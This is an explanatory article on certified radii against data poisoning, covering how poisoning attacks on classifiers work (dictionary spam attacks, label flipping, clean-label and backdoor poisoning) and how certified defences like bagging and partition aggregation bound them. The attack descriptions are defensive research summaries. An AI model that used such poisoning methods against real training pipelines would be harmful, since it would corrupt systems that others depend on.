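# The certified radius against data poisoning: the largest attack on the training data that provably cannot change a classifier's prediction

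## Poisoned training data and guarantees about a single prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. A training algorithm produces the classifier from a training set D, a collection of inputs paired with their labels. These examples often come from sources the classifier's builders do not control, such as public websites or user reports, so an attacker can tamper with them to make the classifier fail. This tampering is called data poisoning. A certified radius applies to the classifier's prediction for a single test input x. It is the largest amount of tampering, usually measured as a number of training examples, that provably cannot change that prediction.

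### Ways of poisoning a training set

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also considers attackers who can delete examples, and allows an attacker to have one of these three abilities or a combination of them.

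Some of the earliest cases involved spam filters. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message. They assumed an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on the mail its staff receive. Their attacker inserts training examples by sending emails full of ordinary words (one version used an English dictionary of 98,568 entries). The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, so the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts sending legitimate mail that contains them to the spam folder. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

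In a label-flipping attack, the attacker falsifies the labels of training examples without changing the inputs. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes groups of spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to train the filter to let such messages through. Spammers made at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Flipping even a small share of spam labels can markedly weaken a filter, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

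An attacker can also do the reverse and alter the input while its label stays correct. Suppose the target is one particular photograph of an aeroplane. The attacker takes a picture of a frog and changes its pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until a neural network's internal description of the frog nearly coincides with its description of that aeroplane. The picture still shows a frog and still carries the label "frog". A network trained on it tends to place the aeroplane among the frogs as well. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and inspection is a poor remedy for it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators looked through data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels. (Backdoor attacks go further and also place a trigger in the test input.)

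### Overall accuracy and the single prediction

The dictionary attack ruins the filter for everyone. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, which they illustrate with a contractor who wants the victim to miss rival bids. The contractor sends the victim spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. The filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam, while other mail arrives much as before.

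NIST points out that an attack on overall accuracy usually shows up in the performance figures that operators already monitor. A targeted attack is harder for a defender to notice because it may change one prediction among many thousands, which barely affects those figures.

Even without an attack, stable accuracy is no evidence that a given prediction is stable. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) repeatedly trained the same kind of classifier on random resamples of each of nine chemistry datasets. Between two such trainings, accuracy changed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while the predicted label changed for 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. Accuracy changed less because predictions that went from right to wrong largely cancelled those that went from wrong to right. Two resamples have only about 40% of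 the original examples in common, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of changing a handful of examples.

Guarantees against poisoning can likewise concern either average accuracy or a single prediction. Some earlier work proved that a classifier would keep a certain average accuracy despite poisoning, assuming that the clean training data and the test data come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, distinguish these results from their own because they give no assurance about any specific test input. A patient whose scan a classifier reads, or a company whose bid it filters, would want assurance about that one input. A certified radius provides this kind of guarantee without any assumption about where the data came from. It guarantees only that the prediction will be the same as the one from the training set in hand, and that prediction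 may be wrong.

### Defences that pass tests and defences that come with proofs

Nelson and colleagues also built a defence. Before accepting an email into the training set, the defender trains small filters with and without it, and rejects the email if including it makes them noticeably worse on a sample of existing mail. In preliminary experiments this caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no harmless ones. On average, adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filters recognised correctly by at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence failed against the contractor's attack, which targets an email that has not arrived yet and so may have no measurable effect on the existing mail.

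Anyone who tested only the dictionary attack would have reported a perfect defence. An attacker chooses an attack after the defence is designed, often knowing what the defence is, and can pick one its designers did not try. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, later got past several common data filters at once, in part by placing poisoned examples close together so that none looked like an outlier.

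Defences against altered test inputs, a related problem with a longer literature, have fared no better. NIST reports that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs and another team circumvented 13 published defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call a defence empirical if it seems to withstand known attacks, and they observe that passing a test shows only that one particular attack failed. *RRISE* (2026) still describes empirical defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

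Testing cannot cover every possible attack because there are too many. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes. An attacker who changes exactly three labels can produce about 26 million billion different training sets, and simulating one attack checks only one of them. If the attacker can insert arbitrary images, the number is far larger.

In a certified defence, the defender first states what the attacker can do, for instance change up to three labels, and then proves that no training set the attacker could produce this way would change the prediction at x. The proof limits how much influence any permitted change could have, so the defender does not have to check every possible training set. It does not depend on secrecy either. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues,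 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and its parameters at every step of training, and restricts only the changes this attacker can make to the data. That restriction becomes the weak point, because a guarantee against three changed labels does not cover a fourth, or three inserted images.

### Training and prediction as one function

For poisoning, it helps to fix the input x and let the training set vary, instead of fixing the model and varying the input as usual. Training on a dataset D produces a model, which assigns x a label, so the two steps together form a function from datasets to labels. Chen and colleagues write this function as f_x(D), and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write it as A(D, x), where A is the training algorithm. A poisoning attack replaces D with another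 dataset D′, and succeeds on x only if f_x(D′) differs from f_x(D).

A simple example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common label in its training set. Trained on 60 spam emails and 40 legitimate ones, it returns "spam". It still returns "spam" if 19 legitimate emails are added, but a twentieth creates a tie. The label counts directly show how many added emails the prediction can withstand. This can't be read directly from a neural network's training data, because training involves a long sequence of small parameter updates, and a single altered example may affect every update after it is first used. Most of the difficulty in computing a certified radius comes from this dependence, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with it.

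The guarantee treats the predicted label as a function of the training dataset, so the same dataset must always produce the same label. Ordinary neural network training does not ensure this, because it starts from random parameter values and reads the examples in random order. Differences in hardware can also alter the result. If two training runs on an unpoisoned D give different labels for x, the question of whether poisoning changed the prediction has no clear answer.

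One remedy is to remove the randomness. Before training, Levine and Feizi sort the examples (images are sorted by their pixel values) and fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. The outcome then depends only on which examples the dataset contains, not on the order in which they were stored. Sosnin and colleagues also fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and they have each poisoned example take the place of the one it replaces. They note that their guarantee holds only for one particular seed, so it does not cover a model retrained with another.

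The other remedy is to keep the randomness and average over it. For each label j, Jia and colleagues define p_j as the probability that a randomly trained model assigns j to x, and they take the label with the largest probability as the prediction. These probabilities depend only on D, x and the training procedure, so the prediction is again a function of the dataset (ties aside). In practice nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by training a limited number of models, say a thousand. The resulting guarantee therefore holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

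### Majority voting

Averaging over models is also the most common way to make a prediction hard to change. An ensemble is a group of models that predict together. One training algorithm, the base learner, runs several times on different parts or samples of the data, and each run produces a base model. Each base model votes for a label at x, and the ensemble predicts the label with the most votes. People call this a majority vote even when the winning label has less than half of the votes, which can happen with more than two classes.

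Jia and colleagues illustrate the point with three base models and one poisoned example. Each model trains on a random sample of the training set, and the poisoned example is in only one of the three samples. The other two models are unaffected, and if both give the correct label, they outvote the third. With more models, the attacker similarly has to change enough votes to close the vote gap, which is the difference between the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up.

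All this depends on the base models training on different data. If each trained on the whole of D, one poisoned example could affect every model's vote. Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments are relevant here, though they again involved no attacker. Combining five models, each trained on its own random resample, cut the share of changed predictions by 40 to 54% on every dataset. Combining five models trained on the same resample from different random starts brought no consistent improvement.

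Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, means training on random resamples and combining the results. It was introduced in 1996 to improve accuracy. Researchers had proposed it as an empirical defence against poisoning by 2011, but proofs that it protects individual predictions came only in 2020.

### Where the word "radius" comes from

The term "certified radius" comes from the study of altered test inputs, where training is finished and the attacker changes the input x itself, such as by adjusting the pixels of an image. Cohen and colleagues prove that their classifiers' prediction is constant inside a ball around x, and the certified radius is the radius of that ball. If a straight line separates two classes, for example, no change to x smaller than its distance from the line can move it to the other side. Distance here means ordinary Euclidean distance over all the pixel values at once.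 On the scale that Cohen and colleagues use, a radius of 1 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white, or ten pixels by 80 of 255 brightness levels each.

Work on poisoning applies the same idea to datasets. The radius is measured from the training set, and the distance to another dataset is typically the number of examples by which the two differ. Chen and colleagues kept the name "certified radius", Jia and colleagues call their version the "certified poisoning size", and Levine and Feizi use the term "certificate".

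## The definition of the certified radius

Let P_ρ(D) be the set of all datasets that an attacker with budget ρ can turn D into, where the budget is usually a number of training examples. In 2020 Chen and colleagues defined the certified radius at an input x as the largest ρ for which

f_x(D′) = f_x(D) for every D′ in P_ρ(D).

This equation, the invariance condition, requires training on any dataset within the attacker's reach to give the same prediction at x as training on D. The poisoning model is the rule that determines which datasets are within reach. Chen and colleagues consider six poisoning models, which differ in whether the attacker may insert, delete or modify examples.

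The condition is slightly older than this definition. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) states it for a chosen set of altered training sets and checks only whether it holds, without searching for the largest budget. In one test, its software proved in 90 seconds that a decision tree would classify a certain handwritten digit as a seven even if up to 192 of its roughly 13,000 training examples were poisoned.

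### What the condition requires

The subscript x means that the radius applies to one input. A spam filter might tolerate up to forty altered training examples without changing its prediction for a blatant advertisement, but none for a borderline newsletter.

The radius is also specific to one training set, the centre dataset D, from which the attacker's changes are counted. If the filter's owner retrains it on newer mail, D changes and the old radius no longer applies. D need not be clean. The decision-tree paper describes a defender who suspects that an attacker contributed 10 of the training examples but doesn't know which ones. The defender then considers every dataset that can be made by removing up to 10 examples from D, one of which is the clean set that D would have been without the attack. If all these datasets lead to the same label at x, the suspect examples made no difference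 to that prediction.

The label must stay the same for every reachable dataset, so a single one that changes it breaks the condition, even if no real attacker would have the knowledge or luck to find that dataset. But the condition covers only the label at x. It would still hold if poisoning cut the winning class from 95% of an ensemble's votes to 51%, or ruined the predictions for a thousand other inputs.

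If training is random, a classifier's prediction can change even when the training data doesn't, which complicates the requirement that the label stay the same. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, distinguish two settings. In their default setting, the random seed is fixed and the attacker may know it. In a weaker setting, the defender retrains with fresh randomness after the attack, and the prediction only has to be right with high probability. They show that learning can succeed in both settings, but their result for the weaker one doesn't certify individual predictions.

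### Why there is a largest budget

All six poisoning models let the attacker make *at most* ρ changes, so each set P_ρ(D) contains the sets for all smaller budgets. For example, P_5(D) contains P_3(D). If the invariance condition is true for one budget, it is therefore true for every smaller budget. It is always true for a budget of zero, because P_0(D) contains only D. As the budget grows, the condition can switch from true to false only once, and the radius is the last budget before the switch.

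The definition allows at most ρ changes because a definition with *exactly* ρ changes might give no largest safe budget. For example, a classifier could return "spam" if its training set has an even number of examples and "legitimate" if the number is odd. Its prediction changes only when an odd number of examples is inserted, so every even budget would count as safe, and there would be no largest one. Someone could truthfully report that the prediction survives exactly 1,000 insertions, although a single insertion changes it. Under the "at most" rule, the radius of this classifier is correctly 0.

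### Two classifiers whose radius is easy to find

Some classifiers satisfy the condition for every budget. A filter that returns "legitimate" for every email, whatever its training data, is useless, but it has an infinite radius at every input because no poisoned dataset can influence it. An infinite radius is a bad sign in a classifier that is supposed to learn, because a classifier that follows its data would also follow reversed labels. Gao and colleagues point out that if the attacker can flip all the labels, then in natural settings no prediction has infinite robustness.

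The other example is the earlier majority-label classifier, which always returns the most common label in its training set of 60 spam emails and 40 legitimate ones. Suppose the attacker flips labels instead of adding emails, and a tie goes to "legitimate". Each flip from "spam" to "legitimate" lowers the spam count by one and raises the legitimate count by one, so the lead of 20 shrinks by two. After nine flips the count is 51 to 49 and the prediction is still "spam". A tenth flip makes it 50 to 50, and the prediction changes to "legitimate".

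The exact radius is therefore 9. It is at least 9 because no set of nine or fewer flips can leave "spam" with fewer than 51 examples, and it is less than 10 because one particular set of ten flips changes the prediction. If ties went to the leader, the radius would be 10. Under the original tie rule, inserting 19 emails could not change the same classifier's prediction, so a radius means little unless the poisoning model is stated with it.

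### The exact radius, the certified radius and the best known attack

For the majority-label classifier, we can find the exact radius by counting the training labels. For most classifiers nobody knows the exact radius, but defenders can prove lower bounds on it, and attackers can establish upper bounds by finding attacks that change the prediction.

Suppose the defender of the 60–40 dataset has seen only a sample of the labels and can be sure only that at least 55 of the 100 are "spam". The defender can prove that four flips are harmless, since at least 51 "spam" labels would remain, but cannot prove it for five, so the certified radius is 4. Now suppose the only attack anyone has tried flips labels at random. Some of its flips turn "legitimate" labels into "spam" and cancel out others, so it needs about 50 flips on average to produce a tie. The true limit, 9, lies between these two numbers.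 A defender who judged safety by the failure of smaller random attacks would have overestimated the limit about fivefold.

In general, the certified radius is at most the exact radius, and the exact radius is smaller than the size of any successful attack. Sosnin and colleagues use two terms from software verification to describe methods for computing this lower bound. A method is sound if it never certifies a false guarantee, and complete if it certifies every true one. A sound method can underestimate the exact radius but never overestimate it. A method that is both sound and complete returns the exact radius, which Sosnin and colleagues achieve for some small models.

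The published terminology blurs this distinction. Chen and colleagues define the radius as the largest ρ that satisfies the condition, whether or not anyone can prove it, which makes it the exact radius. Their algorithm returns a different quantity. It trains many base models (1,000 for the digit datasets) on random subsets of D and counts their votes at x. It then uses the counts to compute a cautiously low estimate of the winning class's vote probability and a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. A formula, δ(ρ), gives a vote gap sufficient to withstand ρ poisoned examples, and the algorithm returns the largest ρ for which δ(ρ) is no greater than the difference between the two estimates. Because δ(0) is zero, a returned radius of 0 means that the winner is clear but the algorithm cannot certify the prediction against even one poisoned example. If the winner is in doubt, the algorithm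 abstains.

The returned radius can be smaller than the exact radius for two reasons. The estimates are pessimistic by design, and the formula assumes that every base model whose subset contains a poisoned example votes the way the attacker wants, although many of those models would vote as before. Whether a larger radius could be proved from the votes alone is a separate question, called tightness. The estimates can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% in the experiments, and the returned radius is then too large.

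*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for label flips, with more careful terminology. The "certified radius" is the largest number of flips that cannot change the prediction, and a "certificate" is any proven lower bound on that radius. A certificate is exact if it equals the radius. Most experimental papers instead use "certified radius" for the lower bound they prove.

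*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, against an attacker who flips training labels. It does not assume any particular training algorithm. It looks for the fewest flips after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and also gives x the label the attacker wants. Trying every single flip, then every pair, then every triple would find this number, but the time required grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The paper proves that even deciding whether the number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which makes a fast method for all cases unlikely.

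They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on the number of label flips needed to change the prediction for a test input x. For the lower bound, they cut the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly in each part and add up the answers. A classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits each part, so the true number cannot be less than this sum. For the upper bound, they add many copies of x carrying the attacker's label, train an ordinary classifier, and count how many of the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping the labels of those examples produces a dataset that this classifier fits while giving x the attacker's label. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542. The lower bound was zero for the median test input but above 500 for 5% of them, so the average is a poor guide to any one prediction.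 For one handwritten 0, flipping the labels of two training images was enough to make a linear classifier classify it as a 4.

Neither figure bounds the exact radius of a specific training procedure, because a real learner need not pick the classifier the attacker wants or fit every training label. On the census data, flipping the labels behind the upper bound and retraining gave the test input the attacker's label only about a third of the time.

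### The largest safe budget or the smallest harmful one

Papers also disagree about whether to report the largest attack that cannot change the prediction or the smallest one that can. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies the certified radius to generated text and defines a "stability radius" as the smallest budget with which an attacker can change the output. For the majority-label classifier under label flips, this convention gives 10, while Chen and colleagues' gives 9. Gupta and colleagues also use the smallest harmful number, and note that other authors prefer the largest harmless one, which is always one less.

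Papers differ on whether the guarantee covers an attack exactly as large as the certified radius, and the difference can be easy to miss because the formulas differ only in using < or ≤. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) define a certificate as a number such that the prediction stays the same if the distance between the two datasets is strictly less than it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states its guarantee for distances less than or equal to the radius. Gao and colleagues mix the two conventions in one definition. In words, a certificate of b means that an attack with budget b cannot change the prediction, but the accompanying formula only requires that a successful attack needs a budget of at least b, which would allow an attack of exactly b to succeed.

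An error of one hardly matters for a radius of several hundred, but it matters a good deal for the small radii that are common on harder datasets. Under Chen and colleagues' convention, a radius of 1 means that no single change can alter the prediction. Under Ghitu and Wicker's, it means that a single change can alter it, so the defender has no protection. From here on, "radius" means the largest safe budget.

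### Invariance, correctness and certified accuracy

The invariance condition does not depend on the true label of x, so a spam filter that misclassifies a legitimate invoice with a radius of 50 will still misclassify it after any 50 changes to the training data. Gao and colleagues consider a weaker certificate that must be valid only when the prediction is correct. They point out that a learner usually cannot be certain which of its predictions are correct, and that the known methods provide the stronger guarantee anyway. When they measure robustness against the true label instead, an input that the classifier already gets wrong has a robustness of zero, because the attacker does not need to change anything.

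Researchers judge a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at ρ, the share of test inputs that it predicts correctly and with a certified radius of at least ρ. Rezaei and colleagues call this the certified fraction. At ρ = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, apart from any inputs on which the method abstains, and it never rises as ρ grows. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of drawing random subsets from a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s. With subsets of about ten images, certified accuracy reached zero at budgets of 855, 857 and 868 out of 13,007 training images for the three methods. Beyond those budgets, the methods could not guarantee any correct prediction, though many may well have been safe.

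Certified accuracy is also a conservative estimate of accuracy under attack. No poisoned dataset within the attacker's budget can reduce accuracy on the test set below it. The calculation allows for a separate poisoned dataset for each test input, but a real attacker must choose one dataset for all of them. A dataset designed to attack one input may work poorly against most of the others.

Suppose 60% of the test emails are spam. The majority-label filter, trained on the 60–40 dataset, labels every email spam, so its certified accuracy is 60% for budgets up to 9 flips and 0% for larger budgets. The constant filter, which labels every email legitimate, has a certified accuracy of 40% at every budget. It therefore scores higher from ten flips onwards, even though it ignores the training data. A certified accuracy at a large budget is impressive only if it exceeds that of a fixed guess, which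 is about 10% for ten equally common classes and about 50% for two.

### Bounds on overall loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a guarantee about average performance instead of a single prediction. It bounds the test loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions averaged over all the inputs the classifier might receive. The attacker adds poisoned examples amounting to some fraction of the clean data. The defender discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their class and trains on the rest.

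The worst possible test loss is too hard to compute directly, so "Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" replaces it with something easier. The paper first substitutes the loss on the clean training data, which is close to the test loss if the dataset is large enough. It then adds the loss on the poisoned examples, which cannot lower the total because a loss is never negative. Finally, it assumes that discarding outliers removes little of importance from the clean data. In the resulting problem, the attacker chooses examples to make the training loss high and the defender fits a model to make it low. For the kind of loss the paper uses, an efficient algorithm computes an upper limit on the outcome and also produces a matching attack.

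On handwritten 1s and 7s, the error rate was certified to stay at or below 7% even if the attacker added 30% poisoned data, and the strongest attack tried reached 4%. This guarantee assumed that the defender knew the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size pushed the error to 40%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against a defender who knew the true centres.

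An error limit of 7% allows 70 mistakes in every 1,000 images, and an attacker's single target could be one of them. The limit is also approximate, and computing it requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage and not as a guarantee for a deployed system. A certified radius doesn't rely on such approximations and can be centred on whatever dataset the defender has, but it covers only the input x. Certified accuracy is closer to an overall guarantee, but it covers only the test inputs in the sample.

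### The test-time radius

To obtain the older certified radius, against altered test inputs, Cohen and colleagues use a classifier that adds random noise to x many times and returns the most frequent label. If the two most frequent labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The further p_A is ahead of p_B, the larger the radius.

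Both probabilities depend on the trained model and therefore on the training data, so a poisoner can also target the test-time radius. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) tried to shrink this radius for a whole class of images. They altered training images of that class too slightly for a person to notice and left the labels correct. To choose the alterations, they repeatedly simulated the victim's training and adjusted the pixels to reduce the resulting model's average radius.

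Poisoning reduced the average radius for ships in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 0.52 to 0.06 when the victim used the simplest of three training methods. The share of ship images that the classifier labelled correctly with a radius above zero fell from 86% to 27%. Across all three methods, two datasets and several noise levels, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Poisoned images designed against one training method also worked against the others.

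The test-time certificates were still correct for the model the victim had trained, but the attack had left that model with less robustness to certify. A large test-time radius is therefore not evidence of a large radius against poisoning, or vice versa. Except for the constant filter, a filter's prediction may stay the same under any 100 changes to the training set but change when someone edits one word of the email.

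## What counts as one unit of attack

The protection a radius of 9 gives depends on its unit, which might be inserted emails, flipped labels or the total change in brightness across a collection of images. Comparing two radii therefore requires knowing the unit of each.

### Insertions, deletions and modifications

The six poisoning models of Chen and colleagues limit how many examples an attacker can affect, but not what the attacker does to each one. In the simplest three, the attacker may only insert, only delete or only modify up to ρ examples. A modification can change the input, the label or both. The other three models allow inserting and modifying, deleting and modifying, or all three, with at most ρ operations in total.

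An attacker who may do all three can reach every dataset that a more restricted attacker can reach with the same budget. A radius proved against the most general attacker therefore holds under all six models, but the radius for a more restricted attacker may be larger. For example, if people can add reviews to a website but cannot edit or remove anyone else's, the certificate only needs to cover insertions, and its radius may be larger than the general one.

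For bagging, where each base model trains on a random sample of the training set, Jia and colleagues give a separate formula for each kind of change. With 60,000 training examples, samples of 100, and a vote gap of 50 percentage points, the formulas certify 172 modifications, 243 insertions or 414 deletions. Deletions do the least damage because they can remove votes for the winning label but cannot create new votes for the runner-up. Insertions dilute the existing votes with ones the attacker controls, and modifications can turn votes for the winner directly into votes for the runner-up.

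A classifier's radius against one kind of change may not indicate its radius against another. The earlier example classifier returns "spam" whenever its training set has an even number of examples. Modifying examples never changes that number, so the classifier's radius against modifications is infinite, but inserting a single example changes its prediction.

The same gap can appear in practical methods. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies against small alterations, removal, and one-for-one replacement, each with its own limit on the number of examples. Removal also matters outside security, for instance when people exercise a legal right to have their data deleted and a company wants to know whether a prediction would stay the same. Although the paper describes replacement as the more general case, a guarantee against it does not automatically cover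 removal, because removing an example leaves a smaller dataset than any one-for-one replacement can produce.

### Two distances between datasets

Chen and colleagues leave out the combination of insertion and deletion without modification, on the grounds that deleting k examples and inserting k others has the same effect as modifying k examples. The resulting datasets are the same, but if each insertion and each deletion uses one unit of the budget, replacing an example this way uses two units, while modifying it uses one.

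Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples found in exactly one of them. Altering an example, even if only its label changes, counts as two because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

Jia and colleagues use a different distance for bagging:

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

where |D| is the number of examples in D, and D ∩ D′ contains the examples that the two datasets share. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns D into D′. To compare the two distances, let a be the number of original examples missing from D′ and b the number of new ones in it. The symmetric difference is a + b, and the bagging distance is whichever of a and b is larger. Four modifications give a = b = 4, which is a distance of 8 in the first unit and 4 in the second.

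A radius of 9 in symmetric difference covers nine insertions or nine deletions, but only four modifications, because each modification counts as two. A radius of 9 in the bagging distance covers any nine insertions, deletions or modifications. A bagging radius of r is also a valid radius of r in symmetric difference, but a symmetric-difference radius has to be halved and rounded down to be valid in the bagging distance.

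The exact radius of the majority-label classifier depends on the unit of attack. With 60 spam emails, 40 legitimate ones and ties going to "legitimate", spam leads by 20. Inserting or deleting one email can reduce that lead by only one, while modifying an email or flipping its label can reduce it by two.

| What the attacker may do | Exact radius |
|---|---|
| Insert emails | 19 |
| Delete emails | 19 |
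| Insert and delete emails (symmetric difference) | 19 |
| Flip labels | 9 |
| Modify emails | 9 |
| Insert, delete and modify emails (bagging distance) | 9 |

Halving the symmetric-difference radius of 19 and rounding down gives 9, the exact radius for modifications. Converting in the other direction considerably understates the classifier's robustness. Someone who knew only the 9 in the last row could guarantee protection against only nine insertions, although the classifier withstands 19.

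Units also matter when comparing published certificates. Levine and Feizi remark that bagging's median certificates are smaller than theirs. Their best median on the MNIST digits is 509, but this is measured in symmetric difference, which counts each modified image as one removal and one insertion, so it corresponds to 254 modified images.

Halving the radius is sometimes too pessimistic because it ignores how the method works. Levine and Feizi train each base model on a separate part of the data, and in their experiments they assign each image to a part by the sum of its pixel values. Flipping an image's label leaves it in the same part, so the flip affects only one model, even though it counts as two changes in the symmetric difference.

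A defender can also treat different mixtures of insertions and deletions separately. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for training with random noise. For 100 changes there are 101 mixtures, ranging from 100 deletions to 100 insertions. Checking each mixture and keeping the worst result gives a provably stronger guarantee than a single bound that covers them all, but the computation grows with the number of changes allowed.

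### Limits on how far each example can move

All the units so far count a changed example as fully corrupted, whether the attacker brightened one pixel or substituted a different picture. This is too pessimistic for a clean-label attack such as the doctored frog, which works only if the change is too small for a person to notice.

Sosnin and colleagues consider an attacker who can change at most n examples, moving each feature by no more than ε, while ν limits the change to each label. With ε = 0 the attacker can only flip labels, and with ν = 0 the attack is clean-label. They also consider a stronger attacker, who can replace n examples with anything inside a fixed range of values. For data with natural limits, such as pixel brightness, that range can cover every possible input.

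Other methods limit the total change to the training data and let the attacker change any number of examples. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) measures the total as the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the examples move. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses the plain sum of the distances. If an attacker moves 100 images by 0.1 each, the total is 1 under the first rule and 10 under the second.

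Totals like these are hard to convert into numbers of examples. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, replacing one image with another can change it by up to √784 = 28. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest radius that Weber and colleagues reported for a training set of 13,007 images of 1s and 7s was 2 pixels across the entire set. A radius that small covers faint changes to thousands of images, but not the arbitrary replacement of even one.

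### Label-only budgets

A defender may have reason to trust the inputs but not the labels, for instance if it collected the photographs itself but paid strangers to label them. The budget then counts flipped labels, and the defender can rely on all the images.

Levine and Feizi compared a general method with a version that covers only label flips. The general method gives each base model one part of the data. The label-only version gives every base model all the images without labels, plus the labels for its own part. Label flips can't change which part an image belongs to, so each flip affects only one model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the general method's best median certified radius was 9 insertions or deletions, while the label-only version's reached 392 label flips.

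Most of that difference comes from better base models. With the data split into 1,000 parts, each model has about 50 labelled photographs. Models trained on those alone were right 23% of the time, while models that could also learn from the other images were right 76%. The label-only version could therefore use many more parts, which forces an attacker to disturb more models.

The contrast is even greater for the 1s and 7s. A specialised label-only version classified 95.5% of those test images correctly and certified every one of those correct predictions against 5,952 flips, nearly half of the training labels. On the same data, Chen and colleagues' method certified no predictions against arbitrary changes at a budget of 868. The methods also differ, so the unit doesn't explain the entire gap. But a certificate against 5,952 label flips gives no assurance against an attacker who can also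 tamper with the images.

### From a single radius to a region of safe budgets

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe an attacker by four numbers, which they call a threat vector:

(m_p, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te).

m_p is the number of training examples the attacker may change, ε_f is the largest distance the features of any one of them may move, and ε_l is the largest change to its label. The label change is usually either 0 or 1, so ε_l = 0 forbids flips and ε_l = 1 allows them. ε_te is the largest distance the attacker may move the test input. The attacker can only replace examples, so the vector does not describe insertions or deletions.

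Most papers report a radius along one of these axes. Rose and Oprea argue that a tighter limit on one axis can change how large an attack the prediction withstands on another. They therefore define a robustness region, the set of all threat vectors under which the prediction cannot change.

A small example shows what a single radius leaves out. A spam filter is trained on 100 emails, each described by one number between 0 and 1. It returns "spam" if the numbers add up to more than 50. Every number is 0.6, so the total is 60, and the attacker must lower it by 10 to change the prediction.

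If the attacker can set the numbers at will, each altered email lowers the total by at most 0.6. Sixteen altered emails are harmless and a seventeenth changes the prediction, so the exact radius is 16. If no number may move by more than 0.2, the radius rises to 49. If the limit is 0.05, even altering all 100 emails doesn't change the prediction. A limit of 0.6 or more gives the same radius as no limit. The region contains all these combinations, and the radius of 16 alone isn't enough to work out the rest of it.

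For handwritten digits, Rose and Oprea found that limiting how far each poisoned image can move makes the certified radius much larger only if the limit is tight. They trained 10,000 base models on random samples of MNIST with random noise added to the pixels, and certified predictions by bounding how much poisoning could shift the distribution of the noisy data. The certified radius was substantially larger when each poisoned image could move by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 than when there was no limit. With a limit of 2, almost all of this advantage was gone, and the certificate nearly matched that of bagging, which allows arbitrary changes.

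A distance of 2 is small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can reach it by turning four pixels from black to white, or by shifting the brightness of all 784 pixels by about 0.07. Many changes that a person would overlook are therefore too large for the limit to cover.

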